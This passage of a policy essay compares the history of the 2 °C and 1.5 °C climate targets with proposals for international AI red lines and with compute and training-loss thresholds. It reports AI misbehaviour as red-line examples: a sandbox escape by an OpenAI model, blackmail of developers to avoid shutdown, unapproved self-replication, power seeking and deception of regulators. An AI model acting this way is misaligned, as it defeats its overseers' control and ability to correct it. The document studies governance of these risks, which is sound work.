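The economist William Nordhaus first suggested 2 °C in the 1970s, almost in passing. He reasoned that if the world became 2 or 3 °C warmer than it was then, the climate would be outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory", and Jaeger and Jaeger report that by 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion.

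In 1995 a German government advisory council reached the same figure by calculation. It took the highest global average temperature of roughly the last 800,000 years, 16.1 °C, and added half a degree of tolerance to get 16.6 °C. That was 1.3 °C above the average at the time, 15.3 °C. The world had already warmed by 0.7 °C, so the limit was 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. Without the extra half degree, the same calculation gives 1.5 °C. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, notes that the method's creators called all their numerical results provisional. The European Union nevertheless adopted 2 °C in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord made it prominent worldwide in 2009.

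Jaeger and Jaeger examine two ways of defending the 2 °C limit on its merits. It might mark the point where catastrophe begins, but research on Atlantic currents pointed to a limit of about 2.5 °C, and evidence about past sea levels pointed to one below 2 °C. Or it might strike the best balance between costs and benefits. Nordhaus's later model put that balance at about 3.5 °C, whereas curves that fit the figures in Nicholas Stern's review put it near 2 °C. With estimates this far apart, nobody can say whether 2 °C is too high or too low, or by how much.

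Jaeger and Jaeger see no natural break at 2 °C of warming, so they defend the limit as a focal point. The climate record makes the number 2 stand out a little, and people grasp a temperature more easily than parts per million of a gas. They admit that 3 °C might have worked as well, but consider 2 "a much better focal point than, say, 1.5".

### Does a temperature tell anyone what to do?

No country can keep the world below 2 °C by itself in the way that a driver can obey a speed limit. Victor and Kennel (2014), in *Ditch the 2C warming goal*, argue for dropping the target largely for this reason. Kennel said that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to". The two argue that the goal let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action" when most had done little (quoted by edie). They accept that 2 °C was a simple focal point, according to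 National Geographic. They object that governments agreed on a number but not on what to do about it.

They would replace the 2-degree limit with several "vital signs" of the planet's health. In *Getting Over the 2 Degree Limit on Global Warming* (The New York Times, 2014), Victor also asks for goals tied to what governments and firms can deliver.

Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* rejects the claim that nobody can translate 2 °C into limits for countries. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2015) shows how the first step would work. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions since the industrial revolution, so any temperature limit implies a fixed emissions budget. But science can't determine how to divide that budget among countries, and every government can find a principle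 that gives it a generous share.

Vital signs might describe the danger better, but they would probably make coordination harder, because governments would have to agree on which signs mattered and how much. A goal that each country can apply to itself seems more promising. To stop warming at any temperature, the world has to bring net carbon dioxide emissions close to zero, and Knutti and colleagues observe that net-zero targets are easy to communicate and act on. A government can explain zero more easily than its share of a carbon budget, but it still has to choose a date, which it can postpone.

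The same critique finds that 2 °C has been useful for anchoring discussion but ineffective at cutting emissions, and that no scientific assessment ever defended the limit as safe. According to Jaeger and Jaeger, policy makers treated it as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political issue, which may be why so few in either group felt they had to justify it. By 2014 the limit was also hard to question. National Geographic quotes the climate researcher Andrew Jordan as saying that it had acquired "near totemic status" for many nations and campaigners.

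### From 2 °C to 1.5 °C

The 2 °C line made warming below it look acceptable, but Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as common with 1 °C of warming and more than twenty times as common with 2 °C. In 2015 experts in a United Nations review called it inadequate to treat 2 °C as a guardrail below which warming is safe. By then more than a hundred countries supported a limit of 1.5 °C.

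Countries had good reason to disagree about where to set the limit. Knutti and colleagues find little evidence of a single global threshold, but some local systems do have sharp thresholds. A low-lying island could lose its territory at a level of warming that would only be expensive for a rich inland country, so the same limit can be close to ideal for one and far from it for the other. IIASA (2015) quotes Joeri Rogelj, who co-wrote the critique, as saying that a global climate target "will always be a political goal, not a scientific one".

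The Paris Agreement of 2015 aimed to hold warming "well below 2°C" while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C (CICERO, 2017). The tighter limit drew attention to harm that the old one had obscured, and it has since become the number that campaigners and journalists watch most closely. Jaeger and Jaeger evidently underestimated how far campaigning could make 1.5°C stand out. But Knutti and colleagues thought the debate about 1.5°C was disconnected from what governments were doing, and that the world was unlikely to meet the limit without exceeding it first.

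They are now breaking it, at least on some measures. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average global temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial level. *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (Pan, 2026) reports that Europe's Copernicus climate service estimates a more than 99% chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5 °C, as 2024 did. October alone reached 1.75 °C.

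A single hot year doesn't breach the Paris goal, because the goal concerns long-term averages, and this year a strong El Niño may be adding 0.1 to 0.2 °C. Agencies can publish the temperature every month, but they may be able to date the crossing only years later. Until then, people can reasonably disagree about whether the world has crossed a limit that was supposed to have a yes-or-no answer. *Earth has surpassed global warming targets* (Clark, 2026) already describes November's climate summit in Turkey as the first in the age of overshoot.

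It is too early to tell whether governments will lose restraint as a result. In 2015 Knutti and colleagues described a path that could lead to 3 to 5 °C of warming by 2100. Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026) reports that the latest estimate is up to 2.7 °C under current policies. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and cheap solar power probably explains part of the difference. Still, the outlook seems to have improved while the world approached the line.

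In 2010, when they expected the world to exceed 2 °C, Jaeger and Jaeger argued that overshooting no more refutes a climate limit than speeding refutes a speed limit. They took 2 °C as a level to hold in the long run, from about 2100. The United Nations Environment Programme now treats 1.5 °C similarly. Pan reports that in September the programme called for action to keep the overshoot small and short and to bring temperatures back down. If governments accept this, the limit can still guide them after they have crossed it.

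But a speeding driver can brake, whereas countries would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale to bring temperatures back down. Knutti and colleagues warn that they would have to remove even more to offset what thawing permafrost releases. Some of the damage would remain even then. Extinct species would not return, and if the Greenland ice sheet disappeared, it might regrow only in a climate colder than today's. Climate Action Tracker describes the world's current course in the title of *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"* (2026).

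## Calls for international red lines on AI

Campaigners for limits on AI have mostly asked for prohibitions, whereas climate negotiators had to choose a number. The campaigners' best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement in place.

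### What the campaigners want

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Some signatories, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, work for companies that the red lines would bind. Other signatories include the Chinese AI company Z.ai and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

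The campaigners argue that prohibitions deal first with the harms that would be worst and hardest to undo. They also think prohibitions are the easiest rules to establish, because red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". This is a version of the coordination argument, which holds that rivals who could never settle how much risk to accept may still name a few outcomes they all want to avoid.

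In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a graded measure of risk could replace a red line yet. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor's parts may fail. Nobody can do this for AI systems that perform a huge range of tasks in open-ended settings, and studies of catastrophic AI risk have mostly been qualitative. A rule such as "no model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe" would depend on an estimate that experts don't know how to make. The treaties on chemical weapons and landmines don't depend on such an estimate, because governments decided that the risks were intolerable and banned the weapons outright.

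The campaigners leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, and offer only examples. Some would limit what people do with AI, such as using it for mass surveillance. Others would limit what the systems themselves do, such as copying themselves without permission. Someone who mainly wants to ban autonomous weapons and someone who mainly wants to stop self-improving models can therefore sign the same text, agreeing that there should be red lines but not yet on which ones.

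The campaigners have tried to narrow the choice. They held six workshops in five countries within six months, and report that the same six areas came up independently each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" seems too strong, since the same campaign brought the participants together. The list also depends on how one groups the answers. One of the meetings, the Athens Roundtable, settled on seven areas, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The difference matters because the Athens list includes human rights and justice, which has no counterpart among the six.

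### The scientists' statement of 2024

The campaign builds on a March 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines, explicitly as a way for countries to coordinate.

| Subject | What the scientists would rule out | Wording that leaves a threshold open |
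|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | An AI system copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance | New systems of "similar or greater abilities" also count |
| Power seeking | It acts to gain undue power and influence | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | It makes people much better at designing weapons of mass destruction | "Substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | It can carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself | "Serious" financial losses |
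| Deception | It can keep misleading its designers or regulators about the other four | "Consistently" |

Most of these red lines contain a graded measure, although they look like categories. Two governments could both accept the line on weapons and still disagree about whether a given model helps "substantially". If each relied on its own tests, they would face the same problem as the two governments with private estimates of a death toll.

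The scientists also proposed enforcing the red lines by giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their laws met the agreed standards. This resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested where they might lie, describing a system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, as "AI that is too powerful".

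By that standard, a company had already crossed the line. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached the AI company Hugging Face. Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved, but governments had no agreed response to such an escape. If actors cross a line before anyone has promised to enforce it, it may be hard to establish afterwards.

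Two weeks later, the leaders of Finland and Norway made a milder proposal, together with leaders from some twenty countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. The leaders also want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They don't name any thresholds or use the phrase "red line". The original list of countries included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

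Later that week President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But as the visit ended, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also rejected a joint effort with China, arguing that the United States was far ahead and that a leader shouldn't open up its work to a rival.

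On 29 September, Trump instead signed a one-page White House accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". The accord commits the companies to a process for checking their work but states no limit on what they may build.

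On 9 November, some other governments joined researchers and AI companies in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). Ten days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

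With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on the red lines that the campaigners asked for. The campaigners' timetable set a more modest goal for this year, which was for the UN General Assembly to invite negotiations or for a group of willing countries to begin them.

### Why the leading country may refuse

Premise 1, that some dangers can be averted only by several actors together, seems to hold for many of the dangers here. Schwab and colleagues observe that two countries build most of the leading models, while the risks fall on everyone. If American companies stopped releasing models that can help someone make a pandemic virus, but Chinese companies didn't, Americans would still be exposed to that risk.

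But a danger can require joint action without giving each country a reason to take part. Suppose that racing ahead while the other country holds back would gain a country *G*, compared with both holding back. Racing also brings a probability *r* of a disaster that would cost that country *L*. It does better to hold back with the other if

*rL* > *G*.

Let *L* be 100 for both countries. If the leader would gain 10 by racing, it should hold back only if it thinks the risk is above 10%. If the follower would gain 2, it should hold back if it thinks the risk is above 2%. So even if both countries agree the risk is 5%, they would disagree about the limit. The figures are invented, but the pattern fits what the two presidents have said. A follower may also support limits just to slow the leader down, which gives the leader a reason to distrust the offer.

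For a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax, *r* is close to zero. That leader is not in a coordination game, because they do better by racing even if they are certain the other country will hold back. A sharper line would not help, since doubt about what others will do isn't why the leader races. The leader would have to change their mind about the risk, or others would have to make racing less attractive. Analysts interviewed by ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw the same combination of a shared risk and a competition that makes it hard to act on that risk.

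### What other countries already forbid

If the two leading countries won't set red lines, other countries might start with the bans they already have. Schwab and colleagues looked for these bans in twenty jurisdictions that don't host a developer of the most capable models, including the European Union, Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of July 2026, they had found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in laws, draft laws and official guidance.

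Most of these 127 prohibitions would be of little use for an international agreement on the most serious risks. Ninety prohibit a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test a model for an ability before a company releases it, but usually has to wait for a forbidden use to happen. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Schwab and colleagues left out autonomous weapons and other military matters, so defence law may contain some relevant rules.

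Governments also describe the same danger in incompatible ways. On loss of control, an Emirati ethics document rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, while India's guidelines require a person to approve critical actions. The EU's code of practice directs developers not to proceed under certain conditions. Each rule may be sensible, but no two share a threshold or trigger, so negotiators would have no obvious point on which to agree.

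The prohibitions are also weak on detection. Of the 127, 56% don't specify who should detect a breach, and only 14% of the rest, about eight, identify someone other than the party being regulated. Absolute bans do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 specifying no means of detection. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans usually come with a regulator.

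This is a problem for the case for categories. A yes/no rule is supposed to help actors coordinate because they can all tell when someone has broken it, but legislators seem to put the least effort into detection where their language is strictest. The result is more credible because one of the researchers, Caio Machado, works for The Future Society, which helps run the red lines campaign and has no incentive to find that existing bans are a weak basis for red lines.

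### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that can do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They nevertheless split over whether red lines would be a good response, while almost all favoured more transparency.

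Their most interesting objection is that making a red line more precise can separate it from the risk. "Recursive self-improvement" describes what people fear, but nobody can test for it directly. A regulator could instead set the line at a score on a benchmark for research skills. Everyone could check that, but a company might exceed the score without creating any danger, or create the danger at a lower score. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

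This puts premises 3 and 4 in conflict. A concrete line gives actors the shared expectations they need, but it tends to be further from the best place. In the earlier example of the misplaced line, making the line concrete lowers the chance that cooperation fails but raises *d*, the distance from the best place. The trade may still be worth making. One former company researcher, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", seemed to think it was.

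Others worried about timing. Governments may block useful work if they draw a line too early, but a line drawn too late won't help when they need it. One researcher at a leading company expected that any threshold chosen now would look silly in hindsight. Another thought that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult.

Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency over fixed thresholds, for instance through mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Such reports would not establish when to act, but they might make a later limit much easier to enforce. In the earlier examples, published information allowed governments to coordinate on a death toll as easily as on a gas attack.

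The interview sample is small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before the Global Call and before the escape that OpenAI confirmed in 2026, so some answers may have changed.

### Four candidate lines

The theory and the experiments suggest three tests for a proposed red line. It should fall at a natural break, or at least stand out from the points around it. Other actors should be able to see when someone crosses it. It should also burden the main actors about equally, since even a small inequality stopped people from coordinating in the games with X and Y.

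| Proposed line | Natural break? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Equal stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear launch | Yes, at the order to fire | Hardly | Mostly |
| No self-replication without approval | Yes for the act, no for the ability | Sometimes | Mostly |
| No self-improvement without approval | Only where people drop out entirely | Hardly | No |
| No "superintelligence" | No | No agreed test | No |

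In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The line is sharp at the order to fire, which either a person or a machine gives, but less sharp earlier in the process. An officer with four minutes to decide would still formally be in control if software had analyzed the radar data and recommended a strike.

Neither country can inspect the other's command system, so a breach could stay hidden. The agreement can hold anyway because each government has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a war by mistake, though a government that feared a sudden strike on its leaders might find automation more tempting. The agreement shows that rivals can accept a line when they would gain little by crossing it. It is a poor precedent for most of the other proposals because crossing those lines would gain them more.

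**Self-replication.** A tester can determine whether an AI system has copied itself to another computer without permission, because copying involves identifiable actions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by campaigners on the OECD's AI website, contrasts a ban on self-replication with a ban on power-seeking. An AI system might gather more computing power or write persuasively just to finish a harmless task, so it is hard to say when it has gained "undue" influence.

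The proposals usually forbid the ability as well as the act, which makes the line hard to draw because ability varies by degree. IDAIS would rule out systems able to copy themselves without approval, but a model might succeed in 2% of attempts on a well-defended network and 60% on a poorly defended one. "Without approval" also needs careful definition when companies let one agent start many others, because a person may have approved the practice without knowing about each copy.

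Outsiders could sometimes detect that a model had copied itself, for example if a copy turned up on someone else's computer, but they would have to test for the ability to do so. The rarity of breaches is again a problem for such tests. Suppose one new model in twenty can copy itself, and two governments run separate tests that are each right 95% of the time. If one government's test finds the ability, the formula for gas inspections gives only a 50% chance that the other's test has found it too. If a joint laboratory ran the test and published the result, both governments would know they had the same result, even if the test was sometimes wrong.

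Companies and governments have more equal stakes in this line than in the next two, because few of them want a model that spreads without their permission, whether they are ahead or behind. This looks like the most promising of the lines that apply to the AI systems themselves.

**Self-improvement.** IDAIS puts copying and improvement in the same red line, but improvement is a much weaker candidate for a sharp line. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected gradual change, with AI tools first speeding up programmers, then taking over parts of a project, and finally running whole research cycles. One interviewee argued that any AI work involves some automated optimisation, which makes it hard to say where self-improvement begins.

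The only natural break in the automation of AI research is the point where no person takes part any more. A company can avoid crossing it by keeping one engineer to approve each step, even if she no longer understands what she is approving. It can also reach full automation by salami tactics, handing over one more task each month, because no single handover looks decisive. A ban on *any* AI help with AI research would have a clearer boundary, but companies crossed that one long ago.

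Much of the work would happen out of public view. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models with these abilities for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. Several interviewees also thought that whoever automated research first could get far ahead of everyone else. That possibility makes the red line worth having, but it also means the leading company has the most to lose from it.

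A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has the advantage of naming the danger in one word. But AI's abilities improve gradually and in many fields at once, so there is no obvious point at which a system becomes superintelligent, and no agreed test for it.

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that this would criminalise AI that already exists. Legislators need traits that someone can check before it is too late, but systems far short of superintelligence may have some of those traits. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, but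 that ban would also lack a clear boundary.

The US government has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and asked Congress to write the new term into law. According to CBS News, the White House said that Xi had also agreed on the term. Under this usage, even a spam filter counts as super intelligence, and a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI. This makes the word less useful as a focal point, because a label can work as one only if people expect others to understand it as they do.

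### The critics and the campaigners' replies

Sceptics doubt that anyone can make the United States accept international limits on AI. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues that Washington treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that other countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders. They also cite a Chatham House analysis by Wilkinson and co-authors, which concludes that serious coordination will remain blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do, and will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

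The campaigners reply that rivals have agreed to such limits before. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons during the Cold War, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that states declared. These examples offer some support, but states may not declare everything they have, as Syria's later sarin attack showed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also suited the two superpowers, because it restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A comparable agreement on AI might start with dangers that the leaders in AI fear from others, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons.

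Campaigners also point to treaties that smaller countries made without the great powers, including the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out the main developers. Such a treaty might still help to stigmatise certain AI systems, as non-nuclear states helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons, and its members could refuse to buy from companies that crossed the red lines.

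Developers may be unable to show that their models stay within a red line. The article on the OECD's website concedes that for many current language models, "probably they cannot". Developers can't fully trace why these models act as they do, and people keep finding new prompts that get round the safeguards. The campaigners reply that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, whether or not developers know how to meet it. Regulators set safety requirements for nuclear power stations in the same way.

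That position is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that red lines are the least that everyone can accept. If companies had to prove in advance that a model would never help with a biological weapon, whatever a user typed, many of today's models would have to come off the market. Governments that signed up for a few obvious prohibitions might have agreed to stop much of the industry. They could avoid this by requiring only good results on a set of tests, and the article itself suggests starting with clear cases on both sides and narrowing the grey area between them. But someone would then have to choose a threshold for the test results.

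## Thresholds for AI development: compute, training loss and company promises

Existing legal thresholds for AI mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. Since 2023, companies have also published lists of abilities at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. Compute, prediction accuracy and abilities all increase gradually, so someone has to choose where to set each threshold.

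### What a large training run triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

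California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In California, a company that releases a model above that threshold must publish a report about it. If the company's yearly revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

Neither threshold is a ban. If a harmless model exceeds one, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, so companies can tolerate a less precise threshold than they could for a prohibition. A dangerous model below the threshold may avoid these duties altogether, so setting the threshold too high is worse than setting it too low.

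Regulators chose compute partly because a developer can work it out before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would take

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is over the European line and just under the American one. Runs of this size also need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. The other reason was a belief about what compute buys. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that governments largely assumed more advanced abilities would come from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

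Both thresholds are powers of ten, and a legislature would be unlikely to choose a number like 3.7 × 10²⁵. The American figure also had a precedent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and state legislators used it even after President Trump had revoked the order. So a graded measure can supply a focal point, as the 1% formula did for postwar relief. But Europe and the American states still chose different numbers.

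### A line that drifts without anyone moving it

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that some were well below the figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count covers later stages of training as well as pretraining. One reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure says only "most".

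The cause is better algorithms. Suppose they cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. At the assumed rate, efficiency gains would offset that tenfold cut in just over two years.

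Premise 4 is doubtful here even if the threshold was well placed at first, because the best place for it moves every year. A threshold that was worth having in 2023 may not be worth having in 2027. Legislators can lower it, but they will have to do so repeatedly, and they can only guess how far.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks the drift has already had consequences, because relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Relying on that threshold also favours efficient developers. If two companies train equally capable models, one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 6 × 10²⁵, only the first has to comply. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company is more credible when it asks for a rule that is likely to burden it more than its rivals.

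The laws don't test premise 3 much, because each regulator can enforce them alone, but an international agreement would. Some proposals for one rely on governments monitoring every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train such models. Someone replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows. Inspectors would have the same difficulty as the monitors of the nuclear test ban, who can detect large explosions but not small ones.

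A limit on a company's total compute might last longer than a limit on single training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶. But 机器之心 reports that he considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and generating training data.

### How to measure a model's surprise

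Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.5, the loss on the token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it was 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The model's score is the average over all *n* tokens in the test:

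*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. A score of *L* means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of *e*⁻ᴸ.

OpenAI measures this on computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026, scored 0.761, or 47%. An unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732.

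These figures became public on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

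Training loss has several advantages as a basis for limits. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number. It can keep falling for a long time, whereas ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right. Developers also know it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea and linked it to the promises on safety standards in September's White House accord.

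Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was about as far above that range as it was below Astra's. At a loss of 0.693, a model typically assigns a probability of one half to the correct next token, but this isn't a natural threshold, because the loss depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens. Pachocki made the forecast by extending a recent trend, and he writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

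Companies would therefore be in much the same position as Barrett and Dannenberg's players who didn't know the threshold. Lowering training loss from 0.71 to 0.70 might add only slightly to the danger, so announcing a limit of 0.70 would not by itself give a company a reason to stop there.

### Why a loss limit stops the wrong model

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, above all because it can't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

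His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a very large model, whereas o1 and o3 got much of their ability from reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed that no model's loss should fall below 0.89, that limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Changing the limit would not have fixed this. Ruling out o3 would have required a limit above 0.902, and a limit of 0.903 would have ruled out both models but still allowed o1, which also scored higher than GPT-4.5.

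Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index started to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time, and a loss limit would have missed most of the progress that followed.

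Loss can mislead even without reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose a test has ten questions, each with two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets every question right, with a loss of 0.67. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.40 on the tenth, so it gets one question wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

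Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too. A limit based on training loss would therefore err mostly in the dangerous direction, by underestimating what models can do, and developers would have to make it stricter to leave room for later gains in capability.

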